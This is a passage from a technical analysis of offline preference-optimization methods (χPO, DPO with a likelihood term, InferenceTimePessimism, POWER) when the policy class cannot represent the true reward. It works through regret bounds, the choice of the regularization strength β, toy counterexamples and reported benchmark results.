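For a given e, the last two terms balance at β = √(e²/C^π*), where the whole bound equals 3√(C^π*)·e. As the data grow, e² falls to κ·ε_app², and the bound levels off at

3·√(κ·C^π*)·ε_app.

When κ is 1, an approximation error of 0.1 leaves a floor of 0.6 against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient 4, and of 3 against one with coefficient 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second bound is vacuous because regret cannot exceed 1. Halving the approximation error halves the floor, but a larger coverage coefficient raises it, so a class that looks accurate on typical reference responses can still leave a useless bound against a comparison policy that the reference policy covers poorly.

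### Why β cannot keep shrinking

The floor depends on β staying bounded away from zero. Huang and colleagues recommend β proportional to 1/√n when C^π* is unknown, which is sensible in a realizable class, where the reward error shrinks at the same rate. In a misspecified class, the error stops shrinking while β continues to shrink, so the κ·ε_app²/β in the last term grows like √n times the squared approximation error.

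For example, if all constants are one, C^π* = 4, the squared statistical error is 100/n and the squared approximation error is 0.01, the usual schedule is β = √(100/n). The adjusted schedule is β = √(e²/C^π*), where e² is the sum of the two squared errors. It falls from 0.071 at ten thousand comparisons to 0.050 at a million, then stays close to that value.

| Comparisons | Realizable class, usual β | Misspecified class, usual β | Misspecified class, adjusted β |
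|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 10⁶ | 0.07 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| 10⁸ | 0.007 | 10.2 | 0.60 |

At 10,000 comparisons the two kinds of error are equal, and misspecification makes only a modest difference. Under the usual schedule the bound reaches its lowest value, about 0.67, near 60,000 comparisons. After that the bound rises with more data, and at about 530,000 comparisons it passes 1, the largest gap possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A slower schedule, such as β proportional to n^(−1/4), only delays this, because any schedule that sends β to zero eventually makes the bound useless unless the approximation error also goes to zero fast enough.

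Keeping β from shrinking to zero matters much more than setting it exactly right. In this example, the limiting bound is 0.60 at the best long-run value of β, 0.05, and 1.05 when β is four times too large or too small.

Setting β requires a rough estimate of e. The training loss alone does not provide one, since noisy labels keep the loss positive even for a perfect predictor. A second, more flexible reward model can help. The excess loss of π̂ is at most e²/8, so if the second model has a held-out loss lower by 0.00125 per comparison, e must be at least 0.1. Detecting a difference this small at two standard errors takes around 6,400 held-out comparisons if the second model is close to the truth. This method can show that e is large but not that it is small, because if the second model does no better, both may be wrong in the same way.

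### A growing bound is not a growing loss

The bound of 10.2 in the table exceeds the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. The term e²/β is the worst case over every policy that training might produce. In that case the coefficient C^π̂ is about e²/β², which is 10,000 in the last row of the table. The proof allows for this worst case but does not show that it happens. Training would have to produce a policy that far from the reference policy, and the errors in the policy's implicit reward would have to all be overestimates and fall mostly on the responses it generates.

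In some misspecified classes, a smaller β improves the policy. Policies in the first toy class have the same log-odds on both prompts, while the true reward differences are 3 and 1. With unlimited data, χPO learns an implicit reward difference of 1.67, which is wrong on both prompts. At β = 1, the resulting policy gives the first response with probability 0.70, and its expected reward is 0.59 below that of always giving the first response. At β = 0.1, the shortfall is less than one millionth, although the term e²/β is ten times larger. The shortfall is so small because the learned reward difference has the right sign on each prompt, and under weak regularization that is enough for the policy to choose the better response almost every time.

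The fitted reward difference can also have the wrong sign. Suppose instead that the first response is better by 1 on 70 percent of prompts and worse by 3 on the other 30 percent. It is worse by 0.2 on average but still wins 52.6 percent of comparisons, because a loss counts the same whatever its margin. The log-odds are again the same on all prompts, so the best fit is a small reward difference of 0.10 in favour of the first response. At β = 1, training barely moves the policy, which ends 0.003 below the reference policy in average reward. At β = 0.01, the policy almost always gives the first response and ends 0.1 below the reference. Lowering β does cause harm here, but the loss in average reward never exceeds 0.1, while the bound continues to grow.

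### The approximation error changes with β

So far ε_app has been a fixed number, but for a network with a given architecture it changes with β. (The classes that Huang and colleagues build from a set of reward functions are an exception.)

A small β requires large changes in probability. Huang and colleagues show that π_β can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as about 1 + R_max/β or as little as about e^(−R_max/β). Both limits are tight up to constants. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.05, the lower limit is e^(−20). For a 100-token response, this means dividing each token's probability by 1.22, which seems easy enough for a language model. With β = 0.001, the value in the last row of the table, the lower limit is e^(−1000), which means dividing each token's probability by 22,000.

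A class that cannot make such changes can express only smaller and smaller reward differences as β falls. If every probability ratio in the class lies between 1/10 and 10, no implicit reward difference can exceed 14.5β. This limit is 0.73 at β = 0.05 and 0.015 at β = 0.001. At the smaller value, even the best policy in the class implies nearly equal rewards for all responses, so the approximation error is almost as large as the true reward differences.

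For large β, the optimum lies close to the reference policy, so the approximation error depends on which small changes the class permits. Near a ratio of z = 1, the link function has slope 2, so the implicit reward is about 2β(z − 1) plus a constant. If the class contains the reference policy, moving its parameters by a small amount δ makes z − 1 approximately δ times the gradient of log π(y | x). The implicit rewards available at large β are therefore linear combinations of the gradient's components, and they can be large because β multiplies δ. But if no combination matches the true reward differences, the approximation error approaches a positive limit as β grows. Freezing some of the weights removes components from the gradient, which can raise this limit but not lower it.

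The approximation error is worse if the reference policy is outside the class, which could happen when a developer trains a smaller or differently built model on data from a larger one. Every policy in the class then differs from π_ref by some minimum amount. Because β multiplies that difference, the approximation error grows in proportion to β when β is large.

In the curved toy class, the log-odds are θ on the first prompt and θ² on the second, and the true reward differences are 3 and 1. DPO fits these differences exactly at β = 9. With χPO's link, the exact fit moves to β ≈ 4.5, and the approximation error is 0.69 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.1, approaching 1.5 as β goes to zero. As β grows, the error approaches 0.5, because near θ = 0 changing θ shifts the log-odds on the first prompt but barely affects those on the second.

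Realizability at β ≈ 4.5 does not help much. Against "always give the first response", which has coefficient 2, the penalty term β·C^π* is already 9, while no policy can fall short of that rule by more than 2. A class can thus satisfy the assumption of the theorem at a value of β where the theorem promises nothing, and violate it wherever β is small enough to be useful. For a fixed architecture, the real floor is the lowest value of

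√(C^π*)·ε_app(β) + β·C^π* + ε_app(β)²/β

over all β, again with constants set to one. The formula β = √(e²/C^π*) then no longer gives the answer directly, because e changes along with β.

### A reward model with a fixed error

The same three terms appear in a published theorem that doesn't involve a policy class. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what a developer can do at inference time with a fixed language model and a fixed, imperfect reward model r̂. For each prompt, they measure the root-mean-square error ε_RM of r̂ on responses from the reference policy. This error may have any source, including too little data or a reward class that doesn't contain the true reward.

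Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws responses from the policy

π_ref(y | x) · max{ (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0 },

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact optimum of the learned reward minus a pure chi-squared penalty. The method does not need χPO's additional KL term, because it never has to recover a reward from a policy, so responses with zero probability do no harm. To carry it out, the algorithm draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them and estimates λ. It then goes through a fresh batch of responses and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, the second factor in the formula. The first accepted response is the output.

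Once N is larger than about R_max/β, up to a logarithm, the gap to any comparison policy is at most of order

√(C^π*·ε_RM²) + β·C^π* + ε_RM²/β.

With β = √(ε_RM²/C^π*), this bound is of order √(C^π*)·ε_RM, and the paper proves that no method with the same access can improve on this rate in general. The factors V_max and e^(2R_max) are missing because the theorem takes the reward error as given, while χPO must infer rewards from win rates. The policy comes from a formula instead of a network, so ε_RM does not change with β. Huang, Block and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's error, so their bounds may be conservative.

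This result supports the misspecified χPO bound because it shows that chi-squared pessimism tolerates a reward error that does not vanish. But it takes ε_RM as given and does not bound the error that remains after training on preferences. The χPO analysis needed the oracle inequality for that bound. The method also requires more computation to run. With R_max = 1, C^π* = 4 and ε_RM = 0.1, it needs on the order of 20 draws per answer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

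The paper compares the pessimistic method with Best-of-N, a common practice that draws N responses and returns the one r̂ scores highest. A large N in Best-of-N has much the same effect as a small β in the pessimistic method. Up to logarithms and the reward range, the bound for Best-of-N is C^π*/N + √N·ε_RM, which first falls and then rises as N grows. For Best-of-N, the rise reflects a real loss in performance, because for any ε_RM up to 1/4 and any N above a constant, there is a problem where the reward model's error is at most ε_RM and Best-of-N falls short of a well-covered policy by at least the order of √N·ε_RM, up to logarithms. Even the best N only gives a bound of order (C^π*·ε_RM²)^(1/3). With C^π* = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, this is about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the pessimistic method. In one of the paper's experiments, on GSM8K school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N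 rises and then falls as N grows, while that of InferenceTimePessimism does not fall.

### An explicit fitting term in training

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes the approximation error in a theorem about a trained policy. In its setting, an automatic checker marks each response right or wrong, and there are no human comparisons. The training responses come from a behavior policy, which may be an older copy of the model. Training aims at the KL-regularized optimum relative to the current reference policy, and from time to time the trained model becomes the new reference. If every round reaches its target exactly, T rounds at regularization strength β have the same effect as one round at β/T.

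Zhang and Zhang's theorem guarantees that the average reward of the final policy is at least that of the comparison policy, minus a target error ε and a fitting residual. More rounds and more prompts can make ε as small as desired. The residual comes from imperfect fits and includes representation error, which arises when the class does not contain a round's target. Zhang and Zhang state that more data alone does not remove it. For fixed β and coverage, the bound also multiplies the fitting error by a factor that grows with the square of T.

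Increasing the number of rounds T thus acts like lowering β in χPO. It brings the target closer to the highest-reward policy but also makes the guarantee more sensitive to whatever the class cannot represent. If the fit does not improve, increasing T leads to the same difficulty as lowering β on the 1/√n schedule.

However, the theorem does not confirm the χPO bound, because it controls coverage through different assumptions. It assumes a limit on the probability ratio between the trained policy and the behavior policy, or on an average of a power of that ratio. It also requires β to be at least on the order of the response length in tokens, and each policy to stay close to its reference at every token.

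## Does adding a likelihood term still produce pessimism when the policy class is restricted?

χPO gets its pessimism from a stronger penalty on the policy. Another family of methods keeps DPO's KL penalty and adds a second term to the loss, which favours policies that give high probability to certain responses, usually the preferred ones in the data. This term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so people often call the combination DPO+SFT. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call their version Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and prove a single-policy guarantee for it. The proof is about a max-min problem over policies and rewards. It carries over to the loss that developers train only if the implicit rewards of the policy class include the true reward and form a convex set, or something close to one. A network is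 unlikely to satisfy either condition, and the guarantee can fail when just one of them does.

### From a worst-case reward to a likelihood term

A small example shows what the likelihood term is for. Three responses, a, b and c, are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss falls as π(b)/π(a) falls, so every policy with π(b) = 0 and some probability on a minimizes it. One such policy splits its probability evenly between a and the worthless c. Adding a reward for log π(a) leaves only one solution, which is to answer a every time.

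Liu and colleagues derive the term from a different problem. Take a class R of reward functions and a baseline policy π_base. For any reward r, let V_r(π) be the average of r under π minus its average under π_base. (The subtraction is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.) Let ℓ(r) be the average logistic loss of r on the comparisons. The theoretical algorithm outputs the policy that solves

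max over π of min over r in R of { η·[ V_r(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + ℓ(r) }.

The inner minimization finds a reward that fits the data well but gives π a low value, and η sets how much fit is traded for a lower value. A policy scores well only if its value is high under every reward that fits the data. So the pessimism comes from the range of rewards in R, and the KL penalty contributes little to it.

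Nobody can run this directly on a language model, since every candidate policy would need its own search over rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the order, putting the minimum over rewards outside and the maximum over policies inside. This can raise the value in general, but a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 shows that the two values are equal if the objective is concave in π and the reward class R is compact and "convex-like". Concavity holds because Liu and colleagues let π range over all policies that use only responses the reference policy can produce. R is convex-like if, for any two rewards in R and any weighting, it contains a third reward under which every policy's objective value is no higher than the weighted average of its values under the first two. A convex class, such as the bounded rewards that are linear in fixed features, qualifies.

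After the swap, the inner problem has the solution we already know from DPO, π_r proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). This step again needs a policy set large enough to contain π_r. Substituting π_r for r makes the normalizing constants cancel, and what remains, up to a constant, is

DPO loss(π) − ηβ · average of log π(y | x), with y drawn from π_base.

If π_base is the distribution of preferred responses, the second term is the SFT loss on those responses.

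A developer minimizes this loss over networks, so the only rewards considered are the implicit rewards of those networks, and we can define R as that set. Every π_r then belongs to the policy class, and the closed-form step still holds. However, the restriction on policies is now a restriction on R. The assumption that R contains the true reward becomes policy-class realizability. Convexity now requires that, for any two policies π₁ and π₂ in the class, the class also contains the policy proportional to √(π₁π₂) and every other weighted geometric mean of the two. No ordinary architecture has this property. Even a network that could average the next-token scores of two others would not produce their geometric mean over whole responses, because it normalizes the probabilities separately at every token.

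### The bound when the class contains the true reward

Theorem 5.3 of the paper assumes that R contains r* and that all its rewards lie between 0 and R_max. It measures coverage by

c* = the maximum over r in R of [ V_r*(π*) − V_r(π*) ] / err(r),

where err(r) is the root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on pairs from the data. This is the most by which a reward in the class can underrate the comparison policy, per unit of error on the data. (If no reward underrates it, c* is zero.) When the data and the baseline both come from the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives c*² ≤ C^π*. Often c* is smaller, because it counts only errors that some reward in R can make. If R is linear in a few features, a response that never occurs in the data can still be well covered through other responses with similar features. Huang and colleagues concede that coverage measures of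 this finer kind seem out of reach for their own proof technique.

With β = 1/√n and η also proportional to 1/√n, the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

[ (1 + e^(R_max))² · (c*² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / √n.

Here N is a covering number, the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of R closely. The exponential factor arises for the same reason as the one in the χPO bound. The coverage of π̂ does not appear in this bound.

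The constants are much better than χPO's. In the numerical example where the χPO bound was about 21, the explicit form of Theorem 5.3 gives about 0.37, with the reference policy as baseline. This bound is informative because the gap in that example can be as large as 1. However, it holds only for the max-min problem, which nobody can solve in practice. The theorem that transfers it to the RPO loss requires a convex set, and the example's 24 million separate candidates do not form one.

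### The regret split without the true reward

Appendix B.2 of the paper splits the regret into three parts. One part concerns how much a well-fitting reward in R can underrate π*, and it depends only on the coverage of π*. Another is β times the difference between the KL divergences of π* and π̂. The remaining part is the amount by which the pessimistic estimate overrates the trained policy:

min over r in R of { V_r(π̂) + ℓ(r)/η } − V_r*(π̂).

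If R contains r*, the minimum is at most the value at r*, so this part is at most ℓ(r*)/η. The proof uses the condition that R contains r* only here and in the assumption that true rewards are bounded.

Suppose now that r* is outside the class, and put some other reward r° from R in its place. The same part is then at most

ℓ(r*)/η + [ V_r°(π̂) − V_r*(π̂) ] + [ ℓ(r°) − ℓ(r*) ]/η.

The rest of the proof holds unchanged, because its concentration lemma compares each reward in R with the true reward and does not require the true reward to be in R. The bound under misspecification is therefore the original bound plus the two bracketed terms. Liu and colleagues do not state this bound; it is a reading of their proof.

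The second bracket is a penalty for poor fit. If r° is the reward in R closest to the truth, its expected loss exceeds that of r* by at most ε_app²/8, so the penalty is at most about ε_app²/(8η). Since η shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty grows like √n. In the numerical example above, with ε_app = 0.1, the penalty is 0.24 at 92,900 comparisons and 2.4 at a hundred times as many, while the original bound falls from 0.37 to about 0.04. The χPO bound has the same problem when β shrinks too far, and the fix in both cases is to stop shrinking the parameter. If η stops shrinking at about 0.005, the penalty and the coverage term together level off near 0.5.

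No choice of η solves the problem in the first bracket, which is the amount by which r° overrates the trained policy. With the reference policy as baseline, the only general bound on this amount is √(C^π̂)·ε_app. This bound again depends on the coverage of the trained policy, which good coverage of the comparison policy does not limit.

The KL penalty is too weak to help, even if we keep the term −β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref), which the proof drops because it is never positive. Suppose r° overrates a group of responses by 1, and the reference policy produces a response from this group one time in a million. The approximation error is then only about 0.0014, because these responses rarely appear in a pair. A policy that produces only these responses is overrated by 1, but its KL penalty is 0.14 when β = 0.01. For the same policy, the chi-squared part of χPO's penalty would be about 5,000. In the χPO proof,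 this part cancels the error under π̂, whatever the source of the error.

The method itself can fail, not just the proof. Consider one prompt with three responses. The reference policy writes A and B about half the time each, and C one time in a million. The true reward is ½ for A and 0 for B and C. Each reward function in R assigns θ to A, 0 to B and 2θ to C, for some θ between 0 and ½. This class is convex and compact, and always answering A has a coverage coefficient of 2. Nearly all the informative comparisons are between A and B, so the fitted θ is close to ½, and C gets a reward of about 1. The inner minimum can lower C's reward only by lowering θ, which worsens the fit on A and B. At a million comparisons, the prescribed η is so small that θ moves by only a few hundredths.

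The prescribed β is then 0.001, and a policy that always answers C has a KL penalty of 0.014. The learned reward for C is higher than that for A by nearly ½. So the max-min solution answers C almost every time, and its true reward is ¼ below the reference policy's. More data do not change this. Every assumption of the theorem holds except the assumption that R contains r*, and the approximation error is 0.0014. With the same learned rewards and β, a policy trained under the chi-squared penalty would give C a probability of about 0.0005.

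The first bracket is harmless for some classes. If r° is within ε of the true reward on every response, the bracket is at most 2ε for any policy. This is a much stronger requirement than a small average error, because an error on a one-in-a-million response counts as much as an error on a common one. The bracket does harm only when r° overrates π̂, and r° can be any member of R, chosen after π̂ is known. It would therefore be enough if, for every policy that training might produce, R contained some reward that fits the data about as well as the true reward and does not overrate that policy. A class that can lower the rewards of rare responses without changing those of common ones comes closer to this than a rigid class, even if neither contains the true reward.

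### Two policies that no likelihood term can separate

The guarantee can fail when the class is not convex, even if it contains the true reward. DPO with a likelihood term also fails on the four-response example from Huang and colleagues, which has a common response a₀ with reward ½, a filler response with reward 0, and two rare responses, a₁ and a₂. The good rare response is a₁ under candidate reward r₁ and a₂ under candidate reward r₂. The policy class consists of the corresponding optimal policies, π₁ and π₂. The true reward is r₁, so the class is realizable.

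When neither a₁ nor a₂ occurs in the data, π₁ and π₂ have the same DPO loss. They also have the same likelihood term, because they differ only in which of these two rare responses they favour, and the reference policy produces both equally often. The term is still equal if it uses the likelihood of the preferred responses in the data, since only a₀ and the filler appear there. Training may therefore return π₂, however much weight the developer puts on the term.

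The max-min problem does not have this difficulty. When both rewards fit equally well, the worst case for a policy is whichever reward gives it less. The best policy therefore treats a₁ and a₂ alike, which amounts to optimizing the average of r₁ and r₂, a reward of ½ for each of a₀, a₁ and a₂. The table gives the three policies for n = 100 and β = 1/(2 log n), or about 0.11. The last column is the average of log(π/π_ref) under the reference policy, which equals the likelihood term up to a constant.

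| Policy | π(a₀) | π(a₁) | π(a₂) | True value | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (correct) | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.00005 | 0.746 | −2.26 |
| π₂ (wrong) | 0.498 | 0.00005 | 0.498 | 0.249 | −2.26 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 0.971 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.495 | −1.59 |

The max-min solution is the third policy, which does almost as well as always answering a₀, as expected from Theorem 5.3. It isn't in the class {π₁, π₂}, so minimizing the trainable loss over that class can't find it. If we add it, the DPO loss is still tied, but the likelihood term breaks the tie in favour of the cautious policy. So the likelihood term produces pessimism when the class contains the compromise between the rewards that fit the data, and convexity guarantees that it does.

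More regularization does not help either. In their Proposition A.1, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally likely prompt on which a₀ has the small reward log 2/(2 log n) and every other response has zero reward. A heavily regularized policy stays too close to the reference policy and misses this reward. With probability at least 6 percent, the expected reward of DPO+SFT is lower than that of always answering a₀ by at least 1/16 if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by at least log 2/(16 log n) if β is larger. The second quantity halves only when the number of comparisons, n, is squared. χPO's bound on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n, so it halves when n quadruples.

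The construction assumes that ties are broken in favor of the worse policy, but breaking them at random would only halve the probability of failure. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) raises the more serious objection that the example changes the model's parameters for responses that have no samples. If each response had its own parameter, nothing would make gradient descent raise a₂, and the conclusion might not hold. In a real network, though, responses share parameters, so training on some changes the probabilities of others. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their example, in which DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data. Still, two mirror-image policies are much simpler than a network, and we cannot infer from the example how often gradient training of a large model would encounter such a tie.

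Huang and colleagues also find it surprising that an optimistic version of the loss for online training, which subtracts the likelihood term, has guarantees for general policy classes without convexity. One likely reason is that the optimistic version maximizes over rewards as well as policies. The order of two maximizations can be swapped for any policy class, while swapping a maximum and a minimum requires extra conditions.

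### Linear rewards and weighted entropy

In 2024, Cen and colleagues proposed a closely related method, value-incentivized preference optimization. According to Huang and colleagues, its offline guarantee covers linear function approximation, where rewards are linear in known features. Linearity makes the reward class convex, so the swap is valid, but it doesn't fix the regret split. The class with rewards θ, 0 and 2θ is linear, and the max-min solution fails on it because the true reward is missing. Restricting the class to linear rewards to secure convexity also makes it less likely to contain the true reward.

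Rashidinejad and Tian's own method, POWER, also optimizes against a worst-case reward but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y),

in which each response has a non-negative weight w(y). They want the method to learn from responses that the data cover well even when the initial model rarely writes them, and a penalty for leaving the initial model discourages that. Their underlying problem ranges over all stochastic policies, as in RPO. They describe the guarantee as competing with the best policy that the data cover, under "general function approximation". In this literature the phrase means that the reward class need not be linear. It does not mean that the class may lack the true reward: Liu and colleagues use the same phrase and assume that R contains r*. POWER's change of penalty therefore should not be read as an allowance for approximation error.

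The paper also proves two failure results for other methods, using three responses and a softmax policy with parameters between 0 and 1. In both, the data need not come from the initial model. In the first, the data cover the best response well, but one unlucky comparison favours a rarely sampled bad response. With a probability of at least about 10 percent, DPO then ends more than 0.15 below the best policy in the class, and so does χPO for β up to 1/3. Rashidinejad and Tian note that this does not contradict χPO's theorem, which assumes data from the reference policy. They do not show that DPO+SFT fails here.

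DPO+SFT is one of the methods that fail in the second result, where the initial model is already the best policy in the class but the data rarely contain the response it favours. With the same probability, DPO+SFT loses more than 0.1 of average reward, whatever the weight on the likelihood term. A lack of convexity does not cause the failure this time, since the parameters fill a cube and the implicit rewards form a convex set. Theorem 5.3 gives no useful guarantee either, because its coverage term compares π* with the data, and here the data cover the initial model badly.

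The same class is also often misspecified. Its parameters cap the log-odds between two responses at 1, and the initial model belongs to the class, so no implicit reward difference in DPO can exceed 2β. If the true rewards of two responses differ by more than that, no policy in the class can represent the difference. The second result measures the loss against the best policy in the class and attributes it to noise on rarely sampled responses, without separating the effect of the noise from that of the limited class.

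### RPO's measured results

The likelihood term can still be useful without a guarantee. DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses during training, and the term directly opposes this. The counterexamples are also constructed to be worst cases. Liu and colleagues tested RPO in 2024 on two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, following published DPO recipes and changing only the loss. GPT-4 judged the answers on two chat benchmarks and in a direct comparison.

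| Measure | Mistral: RPO | Mistral: DPO | Gemma: RPO | Gemma: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, share of wins (%) | 56.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 23.3 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 15.4 |

RPO scores higher than DPO in every comparison, but by small margins. Each direct comparison uses 150 judged examples, so the standard error is about four percentage points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. The paper lists a single random seed. RPO's η was also chosen by comparing results on held-out data, while DPO has no such parameter to tune.

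In a separate experiment with the Gemma model, where the likelihood term is averaged over tokens, the difference on school mathematics is larger. RPO solves 49.9 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 45.3 percent for DPO and 45.4 percent for the starting model. On the easier part of ARC, a set of science questions, RPO scores 79.1 percent and DPO 75.7 percent, but the two are level on the harder part. They also tie at 54.2 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

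As further evidence, Liu and colleagues report that RPO keeps the probability of the preferred responses notably higher during training than DPO does. This confirms that the likelihood term has its intended effect. It is weak evidence about overoptimization, though, because the loss directly rewards high probability on those responses, and a policy can achieve this while also giving too much probability to a response that is absent from the data. In the example with A, B and C, the max-min solution goes wrong on a response that would appear only about twice in a million comparisons.

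Rashidinejad and Tian report larger gains, up to 13.0 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Those figures are for POWER-DL, which combines the worst-case objective with a procedure that changes the preference labels during training, so they do not show how much the worst-case objective contributes.

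## What does a misspecified direct objective converge to with unlimited data?

With unlimited comparisons, the statistical error disappears, and a direct method converges to the policy in its class whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. Each pair of responses is weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights make no difference if the class can represent the true reward, but otherwise they help determine the resulting policy, which can have a lower average reward than the reference policy.

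### A projection weighted by the data

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected DPO loss minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · kl( p*(y beats y′) ‖ p_π(y beats y′) ),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs of responses. Here n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′, p* is the true win rate, p_π is the win rate that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and kl is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities. The proof takes two lines. The expected logistic loss on a pair equals this divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' picks, and no policy can change the entropy.

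Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards, and the result depends on how often each prompt is compared. The toy class from earlier has the same log-odds on two prompts, whose true reward differences are 3 and 1. Its fitted win rate is the average of the two true win rates, 95 and 73 percent, weighted by each prompt's share of the comparisons. With the same people, preferences and policy class, the fitted reward difference is 1.67 when the prompts are equally common, as before, 2.59 when 90 percent of the comparisons come from the first prompt, and 1.12 when only 10 percent do.

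The same argument applies to the pessimistic methods. χPO minimizes the same sum over a different set of implicit rewards. In RPO, the weight on the likelihood term shrinks like 1/√n, so with unlimited data RPO converges to DPO's solution. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO's solutions depend on the support and quality of the data-generating distribution.

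### Three responses and a reversed preference

Gopalan and colleagues show with a small example how badly the projection can go wrong. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy chooses each with equal probability. The policy class has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ favours A over B. Their implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

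The best response is B, so θ should be negative. But A is better than C, and the class can only express this by raising A and lowering B, so A–C comparisons favour a positive θ. At θ = 0 the class predicts even odds for every pair. A beats C 73.1 percent of the time, so each A–C comparison pushes θ up with a force of 0.231, the excess over one half. Each A–B comparison pushes θ down with a force of 2 × 0.231, since θ moves both responses, and each B–C comparison pushes it down with a force of 0.381. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, θ ends up positive whenever A–C comparisons are more than 3.65 times as common as either.

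With ten times as many A–C comparisons as comparisons of any other pair, the fit is βθ = 0.40. At β = 1, the policy gives A probability 0.47 and B 0.21, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.90. Training has made B, the best response, less likely than it was at the start, and B is now less likely than A although people prefer B. With equal counts of each pair, the fit is βθ = −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

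The calculation uses exact win rates and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimization affects the result. Poor coverage isn't responsible either, because no policy can give a response more than three times its reference probability, so global coverage holds with a small constant. Song and colleagues had shown that DPO needs global coverage, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that their own example shows global coverage is not sufficient when the policy class is misspecified.

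The example depends on the very unequal counts. A uniform reference policy would generate the three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve the policy. The theorem for χPO assumes that pairs come from the reference policy, so it does not cover this example. But developers often train on public data whose responses came from other models, and the pair counts then need not match what the reference policy would produce.

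Equal pair counts don't always help, because the result depends on whether the counts match the policy that training starts from. Suppose the reference policy is the member of the class with θ = 2, which answers A 87 percent of the time and B less than 2 percent. Equal counts again push θ down by 0.43 at β = 1, but the average reward now falls from 0.90 to 0.87. B starts out so rare that most of the probability A loses goes to the worthless C. Pairs drawn from this reference policy would have pushed θ up and raised the average reward.

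A policy can also make the worse of two responses more likely without any misspecification. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, the rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The regularized optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e², which still leaves the worse one about 14 times as likely. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then optimizes a different objective from the regularized one. But under the Bradley-Terry model, with unlimited data and an unrestricted class, DPO's minimum is exactly this optimum. The wrong order comes from the penalty for moving away from a bad reference policy, and a β below about 0.22 would correct it. In the example with A, B and C, a smaller β makes the reversal stronger,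 because θ is 0.40 divided by β.

### Pairs from the reference policy and small reward gaps

If the pairs come from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small, then near that policy DPO moves in a direction that raises the average reward. This holds for any smooth policy class that contains the reference policy, even a misspecified one.

When β is large, the linear approximation used earlier for χPO describes the class well. The implicit reward is then approximately βψ(y)·δ, where ψ(y) is the gradient of log π(y | x) with respect to the parameters, taken at the reference policy, and δ is the change in the parameters.

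The best policy in the class under the regularized objective maximizes approximately

g·δ − (β/2) · δᵀFδ.

The vector g is the gradient of the average true reward. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ψψᵀ under the reference policy, and it measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. The maximum is at δ = F⁻¹g/β (with a pseudo-inverse if F is singular). This is a natural policy gradient step, which measures step size by the change in the policy's output distribution rather than the change in its parameters.

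To compare this with DPO, take small reward differences, for which the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. The weighted sum that DPO minimizes is then approximately one eighth of the average of

( Δr* − βΔψ·δ )²

where Δ denotes a difference between the two responses in a pair. This is ordinary least squares. Since the responses are independent draws from the reference policy, the average of ΔψΔψᵀ is 2F and the average of ΔψΔr* is 2g. The factors of 2 cancel, and the solution is again δ = F⁻¹g/β. To first order, the average reward changes by gᵀF⁻¹g/β, which is never negative.

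*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) credits Kakade with the observation that a natural gradient step solves a least-squares problem. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) build a training method on the same idea, using squared error to fit differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. They show that one Gauss-Newton iteration on this problem, which replaces the policy class with its linear approximation and solves the resulting problem exactly, is a natural policy gradient step.

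Gopalan and colleagues explain geometrically why a misspecified class does no harm here. Near the reference policy, the regularized optimum depends on the reward only through g, so the infinitely many reward functions that share the same g all lead to the same optimum. Among these, the implicit reward of the optimal policy is the smallest when each response is weighted by its reference probability. Least squares with those weights therefore finds the right implicit reward even if the true reward is far from the surface.

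The argument holds only if the weights are right and the loss is approximately quadratic. The weights were wrong in the example with A, B and C. In the next example, the weights are right but the reward gaps are large.

### Large gaps and the flat part of the logistic curve

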